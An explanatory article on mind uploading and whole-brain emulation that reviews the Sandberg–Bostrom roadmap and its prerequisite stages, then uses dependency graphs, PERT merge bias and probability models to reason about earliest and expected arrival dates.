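# Mind uploading and its prerequisite technologies: what a chain of dependencies says about when a capability will arrive

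## What mind uploading is and what it would depend on

Mind uploading is a proposed way to move a human mind onto a computer. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in great detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model, which would then think and behave much as that person did. Researchers usually call the idea whole-brain emulation, a term that also covers animal brains. Nobody has achieved it for any species. Some of the technologies it needs work only on tiny samples of tissue or in very small animals. Forecasters use the list of what is missing to estimate when uploading could arrive.

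Brains process information mainly through neurons, cells that signal to one another. According to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?*, a neuron has a cell body, branch-like dendrites that receive most incoming signals, and an axon that carries a signal away. The signal then crosses a synapse, a small junction at the end of the axon, to reach the next neuron. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses.

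A connectome omits the molecules that help determine how strongly a signal affects the next cell, such as the receptors at the synapse and the ion channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) therefore judge brain preservation methods by how well they keep both the wiring and its molecules.

### Emulation and simulation

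In everyday speech, "simulation" and "emulation" both mean any computer model of something. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave them separate meanings, which most of the field's literature now follows. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes.

Their formal definitions make the difference between simulation and emulation exact. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f gives the next state from the current state and the input I, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives the behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one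 relabelling of the states.

No brain model is likely to meet the strict version. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the original can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might just as well have done.

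The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a large language model (an AI that produces text) trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the internal state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none.

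Some projects train models on brain scans, which hold more information than a diary does. In The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Natalia Mesa describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. Part of the data will come from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons. The model could predict brain signals very well, but it would still be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense because it learns from those signals instead of copying the brain's wiring.

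Usage is looser elsewhere. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons does not call language models brain simulators because their architecture differs from a brain's, but in May 2026 he told the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, that in a sense they are. "Whole brain" has no standard meaning either. Zanichelli and colleagues apply the phrase only to models with at least 90% of the original brain's neurons, and treat whether a model counts as an emulation separately from how faithful it is.

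### A human brain or a particular person

On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, but it doesn't reproduce any particular person. The next level up is the "individual" emulation, which is what people normally mean by mind uploading. Its activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether such a model would be conscious or would really be the same person.

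Forecasts often give a date only for generic emulation. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, estimates when the first human emulation will arrive but says explicitly that this does not mean emulating a specific individual with memories and personality. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to cover everything a model needs, he reasons, and the resulting model would not represent any one person. Anyone who reads his estimate as a date for uploading will probably expect uploading too early.

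How much more a personal emulation would require depends on how brains store memories. There is decent evidence that long-term memory is stored in lasting physical structures. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and McKenzie and colleagues note that long-term memory and personality survive without major damage. This makes it more plausible that a person could be read from preserved tissue, but it does not show which structures matter.

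Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists to imagine having a detailed structural map of one animal's preserved brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. Respondents estimated the chance that anyone could, in theory, use these to build an emulation that reproduced that animal's own long-term memories. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% with recordings from the same animal. These are opinions from a small share of the people invited (about 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the wider group responded), and a median can hide a split. On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would retain enough to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Still, the gap between the two medians suggests that a personal emulation, unlike a generic one, may need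 recordings from that particular brain while it is alive.

### The 2008 roadmap

The modern list of prerequisites goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which grew out of a May 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. They wanted to bring rigour to a subject often discussed vaguely by listing the technologies it required, the main uncertainties and the experiments that could reduce them. They argued that brain emulation suited this approach because its goal was well defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the same argument, citing measurable milestones such as scanning resolution and simulation speed.

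Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap divides the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model. Under these headings it lists twenty narrower capabilities, from chemically treating tissue to creating a virtual environment for a virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues make recording living brains a separate core capability, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom mostly hoped to work out function from the scanned tissue, though they listed how far that was possible as an open question.

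The roadmap's central hypothesis is that one can copy a brain without understanding how the whole of it works. The builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. For example, if rhythmic firing across many neurons turns out to be important for combining ideas, a model with the right neurons and connections will produce the rhythm even if no one knows what it is for. If the hypothesis holds, mind uploading does not require a complete theory of how brains produce thought, which would otherwise be its least predictable prerequisite.

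Sandberg and Bostrom qualify the claim in two ways. Builders still need enough theory to recognise which data matter and enough knowledge of behaviour to tell whether a model is working. The hypothesis also assumes what they call scale separation, which means there is a level of detail below which the particulars don't affect the brain's larger-scale workings. Software that emulates an old computer relies on such a level, since it copies what the processor does with stored data without modelling the electronics underneath. If brains have no such level, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

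The choice of level also changes the other prerequisites. A coarse model that treats each brain region as a single module needs little computing power, but its builders must know what each region computes. A model of individual molecules needs far less understanding of brain function, but perhaps more computing power than anyone will ever have. Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level to lie in between, somewhere from networks of spiking neurons down to the chemistry inside parts of a cell.

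### The sequence of stages

A prerequisite is a technology or piece of knowledge that a given route to a capability requires. A prerequisite chain is the full set of prerequisites for that route and the order in which they depend on one another. The chain for whole-brain emulation by scanning has eight stages.

| Stage | What happens | What one brain needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Chemicals fix the brain's structure in place | Any recordings of this brain while alive |
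| Scan | Microscopes image the tissue finely enough to show synapses | Preservation |
| Trace | Software follows each neuron through the images, and people correct its errors | The scan |
| Record function | Electrodes or microscopes capture what neurons do in a living brain | A living brain, either this one before preservation or others at any time |
| Fit a model | Researchers set the model's parameters to agree with the wiring and the recordings | Tracing and recordings |
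| Run it | A computer updates every neuron and synapse from moment to moment | A fitted model |
| Give it a body | A simulated or robotic body supplies senses and carries out movements | A running model |
| Test it | Researchers compare the model's activity and behaviour with the original's | Recordings for comparison, and a body for tests of behaviour |

The fourth stage is awkward because scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so anyone who wants recordings and wiring from the same individual has to make the recordings first. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore start their account with the living animal. Researchers who settle for recordings from other animals can make them at any time.

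Although a brain has to go through most of these stages in order, the technologies behind them can mature in almost any order. Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases in which work on one had to wait until another was finished. Programmers can improve tracing software on small samples long before anyone scans a whole brain, and makers of computer games improve virtual bodies without drawing on neuroscience. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China in effect rehearsed the sixth stage while the second and third remained out of reach. Schons reports that the team ran a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain and, because nobody had a human connectome, guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan.

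Schons nonetheless describes the pipeline as having "dozens of sequential dependencies", and he has a point. Researchers can't know how much detail a scan must capture until they have built models at several levels of detail and seen which ones work, so the earlier stages depend on results from the last. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a loop, in which each failed test shows what to measure next. Funding also links the stages, though more weakly. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that slow progress in one area can hold back the others by reducing their funding and the demand for their results.

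### The ladder of test animals

Researchers expect to repeat that loop many times in smaller animals before they attempt it in a person. The usual sequence starts with the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and moves on to the fruit fly with about 140,000, the mouse with about 70 million and the human with about 86 billion. The number of neurons grows roughly 500-fold at each of the first two steps and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human.

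The human figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that those data support an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five women, suggests a range of 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for the ladder, since even at 61 billion the human brain would have almost 900 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

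As emulation moves to larger brains, what it can test also changes. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted the invertebrate stage to test learning by training a snail or an insect, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation still responds as the animal had learned to. The result would be the first real evidence on personal emulation, and getting it would not require a human brain. Emulations of larger mammals would then show how well individuality, memories and skills survive the process.

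Even a small brain can be hard to emulate. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but the best recordings still capture only about half of its neurons, partly because the worm bends and thrashes so much that software loses track of them. Schons says an emulation needs at least the wiring, some non-neuronal cells, chemical influences such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity, the changes in wiring through which a brain learns. He says no existing model of any animal has all of these.

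Forecasters thus have a fairly detailed list of what must exist before anyone can upload a mind, and a rough idea of the order. What can they infer from it about when uploading will arrive?

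## Why a missing prerequisite sets an earliest date

The most secure inference from the list is about when uploading will not arrive. It runs as follows:

1. By a given route, the capability requires prerequisite A.
2. A will not be ready before a certain date.
3. No other route will deliver the capability before that date.
4. Therefore the capability will not arrive before that date.

Suppose, as an illustration, that nobody will be able to scan a whole human brain finely enough to show its synapses before 2040. If uploading needs such a scan and no other route is faster, uploading cannot arrive before 2040. Anyone who doubts that conclusion has to doubt one of the premises.

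The argument gives an earliest date, before which the capability cannot arrive, rather than an expected date. A first upload in 2041 would fit the argument, and so would one in 2300 or none at all.

Having every item on the list would not guarantee mind uploading either. The list may be incomplete, and someone still has to pay for the project and make the parts work together. Researchers have long had the worm's wiring diagram and computers that can run a few hundred simple model neurons, yet nobody has emulated the worm.

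Forecasts of AI based on computing power have the same gap. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, partly by estimating the brain's processing power and how soon computers would match it. That estimate gives an earliest date at best, and only if AI needs as much processing power as a brain. To forecast when AI would arrive, he also had to consider how people would create the software.

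The second premise is harder to support for later dates. The largest piece of human brain imaged and reconstructed at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which is less than a millionth of the whole brain. It is therefore easy to rule out a complete scan next year, but ruling one out for 2045 requires guessing how much progress the next two decades will bring.

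### Bostrom's contrast with AI

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, used the argument in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares routes to machines more intelligent than people. He wrote that emulation would not succeed "within the next fifteen years, say", because several difficult precursor technologies did not yet exist. For example, microscopes were too slow to image a whole brain at the necessary resolution, and software for tracing neurons was too unreliable.

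He was less confident about ruling out AI. He thought someone could probably, in principle, write a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design, on an ordinary personal computer of the time. He thought it unlikely, but conceivable, that somebody would soon have the insight to do it.

A forecaster can check how fast the best microscopes are, and a laboratory that needs thousands of faster ones will take years to build them. There is no comparable way to judge how far away a missing insight is. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, illustrates the problem by listing what each route to AGI requires, where AGI is AI at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence. For AGI programmed from scratch, he names two main requirements, computing hardware and "AI research", which covers whatever software research brings AGI closer.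 Nobody can tell how much of that research remains until AGI exists.

This advantage applies mainly to short-term forecasts that emulation won't happen. Over several decades, emulation also depends on discoveries about how neurons work, and their timing is no easier to predict than that of discoveries in AI. Bostrom similarly argues that the brain's existence is strong evidence that machine intelligence is possible, but that we can't use it to predict when AI modelled loosely on the brain will arrive, because the pace of brain science is hard to predict.

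Bostrom's fifteen-year forecast about emulation runs until 2029, and so far it looks likely to hold. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain that makes a simulated body walk, turn and groom itself. The model has 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, but it cannot form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

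AI has advanced much faster. "It's all happening now," Bostrom told The London Standard, according to Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan*. Someone who predicted in 2014 that no computer would converse and write like an educated person by 2026 would have been wrong, and they could not have foreseen the error from a list of missing equipment.

Still, the progress came from companies training ever larger models in data centres full of specialised chips, not from a lone programmer with a personal computer. Outsiders could watch the data centres being built, so AI also had a visible prerequisite. But they could not tell from it how capable a model would become with a given amount of computing.

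### When a new route removes the prerequisite

The third premise is the weakest because it covers routes that nobody has thought of yet, and those routes may not need the same prerequisites.

Even the known routes to emulation have different prerequisites. Eth considers emulation unlikely without nanoscale neural probes, devices that could study what happens inside synapses throughout a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly hoped to work out the same information from preserved tissue, in which case the probes would be unnecessary. Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) describes a "digital twin" that keeps changing along with a living person, and lists updating the model as one of three main barriers. A model made from a preserved brain would not need updating, because the original no longer changes.

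The premise does not hold for AGI. Emulation is one of the three routes to AGI that Eth compares, so a missing brain scanner does not limit how early AGI could arrive by the other two.

The Analytical Engine, which the English inventor Charles Babbage had conceived by 1834, is a well-known case of a long wait. It would have been a programmable, general-purpose computer made of gear wheels and controlled by punched cards. Its separate "store" and "mill" correspond to a modern computer's memory and processor. This arrangement has dominated electronic computers since the mid-1940s, about 110 years after Babbage conceived it.

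Swade (1993), in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, found no evidence from the period for the usual explanation, which is that Victorian workshops could not make the parts precisely enough. That explanation would make precision the missing prerequisite. He led a project at London's Science Museum to build Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine for calculating mathematical tables. The team used parts no more precise than Babbage could have obtained, and the machine completed its first full calculation in November 1991. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, had finished their own, cruder difference engine in 1843, using hand tools and a primitive lathe.

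Money and quarrels seem to have mattered at least as much as technology in Babbage's failure to finish his first difference engine. The engine had cost £17,470 by 1834, when a steam locomotive cost under £1,000. Work stopped after a dispute with his chief engineer over payment, when about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts were finished. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* attributes his failure as much to politics, economics and personalities as to technology.

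The reconstruction leaves open whether the Analytical Engine was affordable or even buildable in the 1830s, because the museum used modern machinery to make repeated parts, and the Analytical Engine was a more sophisticated design that Babbage never seriously tried to build at full scale. But adequate precision existed for the difference engine, and a working machine to Babbage's design still took more than 140 years. The first working general-purpose computers, in the early 1940s, were electromechanical, and the electronic machines that soon replaced them needed no gears, so even a perfect list of the Analytical Engine's prerequisites would have been a poor guide to when computers would arrive.

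Nuclear weapons took far less time. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", which was a fair judgement of the methods then known. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium nuclei can split, and in July 1945 the United States tested a bomb. A forecaster in 1937 could not have listed the steps to a bomb, because no one had yet discovered that uranium nuclei can split.

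Once physicists knew about fission, an earliest date for a bomb became much easier to defend. In early 1939 nobody had more than traces of the separated uranium that a bomb would need, so it was safe to rule out a bomb within a year. A second route opened later with plutonium, which nobody had produced before the winter of 1940–41. The bomb tested in July 1945 used plutonium, but the second route made little difference to the date, since a uranium bomb was ready within weeks of the test.

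For uploading, this suggests that the third premise is reliable over a few years but doubtful over several decades. A discovery in 2027 could open a route that nobody lists today, but the equipment would still take years to build at past rates of engineering.

### Whether an imitation would count

One possible alternative to brain scanning, already in use, is to give an AI model a person's messages, interviews or survey answers and have it respond as that person would. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) includes "mindclones", conscious software avatars, among the ways to preserve a mind. It lists artificial intelligence as their key technology and "Available in unconscious formats" as their status. If a mindclone counts as an upload, most of the prerequisites in the chain are no longer needed.

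Martine Rothblatt, a biotech executive who made the case for mindclones in a 2014 book, argues that they need not copy every aspect of a brain. As The Escapist summarises her reasoning, an airplane flies without copying every aspect of a bird. Bostrom uses the same comparison when discussing AI, but adds that intelligence might turn out to be more like combustion, which people first mastered by copying natural fires.

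The comparison works for flight because anything that stays in the air under control is flying, whatever its mechanism, but whether something is an emulation depends on its mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues' proposed minimum for a brain emulation includes an accurate connectome, diverse cell types and connections that can grow and disappear. A language model trained on someone's writing has none of these, so it is a simulation, however well it imitates the writer.

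Current AI imitations of people are uneven even as simulations. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI models of real individuals and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the models' answers and the humans', where 1 is a perfect match. These digital twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without personal information. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that the twins had more than 500 answers from each participant and were compared with the humans on 164 outcomes.

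Another result looks much better. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues in which models based on two-hour interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a standard social survey 72.8% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can match many survey answers by knowing what most people say, whereas a high correlation across individuals requires predicting how they differ. The models in the two studies also had different information. For uploading, the differences between people matter more, so the weak correlation is probably the more relevant figure.

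Better models and more data may well improve these numbers, but *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) treats every digital twin as "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person. The paper aims only for a twin close enough to be useful.

Training on brain activity would supply some of what text leaves out. The Stanford project to model the human brain will combine functional MRI with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is useful or feasible. Recordings alone are a difficult basis for an emulation because they often fit many different models of the underlying neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues add that no one has recorded individual electrical signals from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Skipping the scan this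 way would therefore require recording technology that is also missing.

So whether imitation defeats the third premise depends on what the forecast is about. Software that a person's friends would mistake for them may arrive long before anyone scans a human brain. The prerequisites for emulation don't constrain that date, but they still limit how soon a person's brain could be emulated. A forecast of "digital immortality" can't be checked unless it specifies which of these it means.

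### Early warning from small animals

A visible chain of prerequisites may also help people tell when human emulation is getting close. Researchers plan to emulate small animals first, and each new animal would make human emulation easier to foresee. Bostrom argues that once they have emulated one animal, the remaining gaps are mostly differences in size, which they could close with more scanning and computing.

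How much warning people get depends on which prerequisite arrives last. If it is scanning or computing power, working emulations of small animals should come before human ones, because the models would already work and small brains need less capacity. An advance as large as going from emulating a fly to emulating a mouse would be hard to miss.

If the last prerequisite to arrive is a good enough model of how neurons behave, there could be much less warning. Laboratories might already have detailed scans of large brains and computers fast enough to run them, but every emulation would fail. Bostrom compares such a failed emulation to a brain having a seizure. Fixing the final error could suddenly make it work, without a series of successful animal emulations first. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) explores the timing statistically.

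Later evidence makes the second case look uncomfortably plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues think that mapping the wiring of ever larger brains is becoming feasible, but that recordings will capture only a small share of their individual neurons for the foreseeable future. Nobody can yet reliably infer what neurons do from their structure. The proposed remedy is to learn that relationship in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply it to mammals. If the field follows that plan, emulating a small animal would still provide the first warning, but a human emulation could follow soon after if the human scan were already finished.

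Neither the scans nor the models are ready yet. The clearest early sign would be an emulated animal that remembers something the original animal learned, but the fly model of March 2026 cannot learn.

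## How the dates of several prerequisites combine

Uploading is missing several prerequisites, each with its own date. Three rules turn those dates into one for the whole:

- When work on one prerequisite can't start until another is finished, their durations add up.
- When people can work on prerequisites side by side, the latest date counts, because the project needs all of them (the maximum rule).
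- When there are alternative routes, the earliest date counts, because any one of them is enough (the minimum rule).

The rules apply directly to earliest dates. Suppose one route to uploading needs a scan of a whole human brain, which nobody can make before 2040, and a fast enough computer, which nobody can build before 2035. Since work on both can go on at once, the earliest date for uploading by that route is 2040. If the only other route can't work before 2050, the earliest date for uploading is still 2040. Expected dates are harder to combine, because the answer also depends on how uncertain each date is and on whether the prerequisites tend to run late together.

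### A small dependency graph

Most projects mix the rules. Here is a simplified plan for a first human emulation, with invented durations:

| Task | Years | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Build fast enough scanners | 12 | Nothing |
| B. Scan and trace one human brain | 3 | A |
| C. Develop better recordings of living neurons | 10 | Nothing |
| D. Learn to predict what neurons do from their structure | 8 | C |
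| E. Build a large enough computer | 6 | Nothing |
| F. Fit the model and run it | 2 | B, D and E |

The dependencies form a graph with three branches that meet at F. The scanning branch (A, then B) takes 15 years, the recording branch (C, then D) takes 18 and the computer takes 6. F can start only after the slowest branch finishes, so the emulation runs in year 20. C–D–F is the critical path, the sequence of dependent tasks that takes the longest, and it sets the shortest possible duration of the project.

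Under this plan, the scanners could arrive three years late without delaying the project, and a breakthrough in computer chips would not change the completion date. An extra year spent on recording methods would delay the project by a year. Speeding up the critical path helps only until another path becomes the longest. If researchers finished D in four years instead of eight, the project would finish only three years sooner, because the scanning branch would then be the longest path.

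### When the waiting times are uncertain

Nobody knows these durations, so a forecaster must use probabilities. The simplest assumption is that a missing prerequisite has the same chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is 10 years, the chance of arrival within t years is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 10% for the first year and 63% for the first ten. The assumption fits brain scanners poorly, because people can watch their progress, but it makes the three rules easy to compare.

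| What must arrive | Average wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-year prerequisite | 10 years | 63% |
| Three 10-year prerequisites side by side | 18.3 years | 25% |
| Three 10-year prerequisites in sequence | 30 years | 8% |
| Either of two independent routes, each with three in sequence | 20.6 years | 15% |
| One 30-year prerequisite | 30 years | 28% |

When three prerequisites are developed side by side, the average time until all of them arrive is the sum of three shorter waits. The first arrives after 10/3 years on average, the next takes another 10/2 years, and the last another 10, for a total of 18.3 years. Each has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years, so the chance that all three do is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%.

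If three prerequisites must be developed one after another, the chance that all three are finished within ten years is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2), or 8%. With a second independent route of the same kind, the chance that both take longer than ten years is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, so the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 15%.

Both cases average 30 years, but the chance of arrival within ten years is 8% for the sequence and 28% for the single prerequisite. The sequence's total is more predictable because a short wait for one prerequisite usually comes with an ordinary or long wait for another. The sequence is also less likely to take more than 60 years, at 6% compared with 14%. An average of 30 years is therefore not enough to tell how likely uploading is within ten.

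### Why a long sequence rarely finishes very early

The difference is greatest in the first few years. If a single prerequisite arrives at a yearly rate r, here 1/10, the chance that it arrives within a short time t is about rt.

If the second of two prerequisites can begin only after the first arrives at time s, it has t − s left, and its chance of arriving by time t is about r(t − s). Multiplying this by r, the first prerequisite's chance of arriving per unit of time, and adding up over every s from 0 to t gives r²t²/2. A third prerequisite in the sequence makes it r³t³/6, and for n prerequisites the chance is about (rt)^n / n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n.

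With n prerequisites, the chance of very early arrival grows as the nth power of time. If there are three, doubling a short deadline multiplies it by about eight. The exact chances in the example are 0.015% within one year and 0.11% within two. A single 30-year prerequisite has a 3.3% chance of arriving within one year, about 200 times as high.

If n prerequisites are developed in parallel and each arrives at rate r, the chance that all of them arrive by a very early time t is about (rt)^n. If each can start only after the previous one is finished, the chance is about (rt)^n/n!, so three prerequisites are roughly six times as likely to all arrive very early in parallel as in sequence.

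Here n is the number of prerequisites still missing, so a chain with seven of its eight parts finished behaves like a single prerequisite. The power law also assumes that each missing part could arrive at any moment once work on it begins. This assumption fails for a part that would take years to build, such as a whole-brain scanner, because its chance of arriving is zero until the earliest date it could be finished.

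### Merge bias

Suppose people are developing three prerequisites side by side, and each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The median date for having all three is therefore later than 2040. If their chances remain equal, it is the date by which each has about a 79% chance of being ready.

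Adding up medians fails for sequences as well, at least when a wait can run far over its median but can't fall far below it. Each 10-year prerequisite in the example has a median wait of 6.9 years. Three of these medians add up to 20.8 years, but the sequence has only a 34% chance of finishing by then.

Project planners met this problem in the 1950s. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) describes work that began in January 1958 on statistical methods for planning the Polaris submarine missile programme. This work produced PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which treats a project as a network of tasks with uncertain durations.

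Planners usually replaced each uncertain duration with its average and then looked for the critical path. Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, recognised that this generally makes a project look shorter than it will be (Möhring, 2012, *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*). His *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (1962) offered a method whose estimate is usually much closer to the true average project length and never further from it.

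The proof is short. Let Y1, Y2 and so on be the uncertain lengths of the paths through the network. The project lasts as long as the longest of them, max(Y1, Y2, …). That maximum is never shorter than any particular path, so its average can't be smaller than any path's average. In symbols, with E for the average,

max(E(Y1), E(Y2), …) ≤ E(max(Y1, Y2, …)).

The planners calculated the project's length from the average time for each job, but they wanted the average length of the whole project. Möhring illustrates the gap with independent parallel jobs that are each equally likely to take any time from 0 to 2. Using the average time for each job gives a project length of 1. With eight such jobs, the average project length is about 1.78, and the chance of finishing by 1 is one in 256.

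The two sides are equal only when one path is certain to be the longest. If recording living neurons, for example, were certain to be the last problem solved, a forecaster could estimate the date for that path and ignore the rest. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* finds that the error is large when several parallel paths have similar average durations and large uncertainties. In its real example, the manager's chances of finishing on time looked very good but were very poor.

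Uploading is probably one of the bad cases, since nobody can say with confidence whether scanning, recording or modelling will finish last. That is also a reason to distrust forecasts that date only a single bottleneck. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* warns that the usual approximations can identify the wrong critical path as well as give a date that is too early. A safer method is to draw a random date for every prerequisite, take the latest, and repeat many times, as Sandberg's 2014 model of brain emulation does.

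Planners now call the added risk of delay where paths meet "merge bias". *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship schedule in which 57 tasks led into one milestone. Even if each task independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have only a 56% chance.

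### Shared causes

Multiplying these probabilities requires the prerequisites to be independent. If the three that are each 50% likely by 2040 always arrived together, the chance of having all of them by then would be 50% instead of 12.5%.

If the prerequisites share a cause such as funding, the chance of having them all lies between the figures for independent and perfectly correlated prerequisites. Suppose there is an even chance that governments fund brain research generously. If they do, each of three prerequisites has an 80% chance of being ready by 2040, and if they don't, each has a 20% chance. Each one still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance of having all three is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³, or 26%, about twice the figure for independent prerequisites.

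Better AI could be another shared cause. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, describes AI as something that could speed up whole-brain emulation, and brain scanning, computing resources and hardware as constraints on it. AI that is good at engineering in general would probably help with these three areas, and a catastrophe that stopped research would delay them all.

The level of biological detail that an emulation needs is a less obvious shared cause. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the range in the 2008 roadmap's estimates of computing needs, from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second for a human brain, to uncertainty about that level. If the high end is right because individual molecules matter, emulation will require scanners that can capture those molecules and research into how they behave, as well as faster computers. A discovery about the detail needed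 would therefore tend to move the dates for all three in the same direction.

Prerequisites can also compete. If scanning and recording groups share a fixed budget, more money for one delays the other, and the chance that both are ready by a given date can be lower than if the two dates were independent. For uploading, the causes that push dates in the same direction seem stronger than this competition, though nobody has measured this.

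When prerequisites must be completed one after another, a shared influence on their durations makes both very early and very late arrival more likely, even if the average stays the same. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) models this by multiplying every task's duration by the same uncertain factor. If the durations are independent, delays in some tasks offset early finishes in others, so the uncertainty in a long sequence becomes small relative to its total duration. With the shared factor, this relative uncertainty never falls below that of the factor itself.

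They compared the two assumptions with records from real projects. In three of one group of five projects, the total time spent on tasks fell in the top or bottom 1% of the range expected under independence, which should rarely happen. In a separate group of nine, eight would have missed deadlines that they had a 90% chance of meeting under PERT's assumptions. The second result is weaker evidence about correlation because its main cause was overly optimistic original estimates.

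In the running example, the 8% chance of finishing within ten years depends heavily on the assumption that the three waits are independent. If there is instead an even chance that AI cuts the average wait for each prerequisite to 5 years, and each otherwise averages 15, the sequence still averages 30 years. But its chance of finishing within ten years rises from 8% to 18%, and its chance of taking more than 60 years rises from 6% to 12%. In the extreme case where all three waits are always equal, the sequence has the same distribution as the single 30-year prerequisite, with a 28% chance of finishing within ten years.

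A backup route helps less when its success is correlated with the first route's. If two three-part routes each have an 8% chance of delivering within ten years, the chance that at least one delivers is 15% if they are independent, but still 8% if they always succeed or fail together. A second route also doesn't remove the need for any prerequisite that both routes share.

### Davidson's models of AGI

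Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied these ideas to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if all they had learned each year since AI research began in 1956 was how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He meant the answer as a starting point, since it ignores everything known about what AI systems can do.

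In the simplest version, AGI is a single goal with a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. Each failed year is evidence that the goal is hard, so after n of them the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n). If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2020, this gives a 4.2% chance that it arrives by the end of 2036.

Davidson then supposed that AGI needs several independent parts, each with its own chance of success, which also falls with every failure. He made each part easier to keep the chance of finishing all of them in the first 100 years at about 25%. Surprisingly, requiring more parts raised the chance of AGI by 2036, to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred.

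The increase follows from his holding the chance of success over the whole century fixed. Needing several parts makes success in the first decades very unlikely, as the power law implies, so success has to be more likely later, and 2036 is 80 years after the start. He also assumed only that at least one part was still missing in 2020, so most of the parts might already have been finished after those 64 years.

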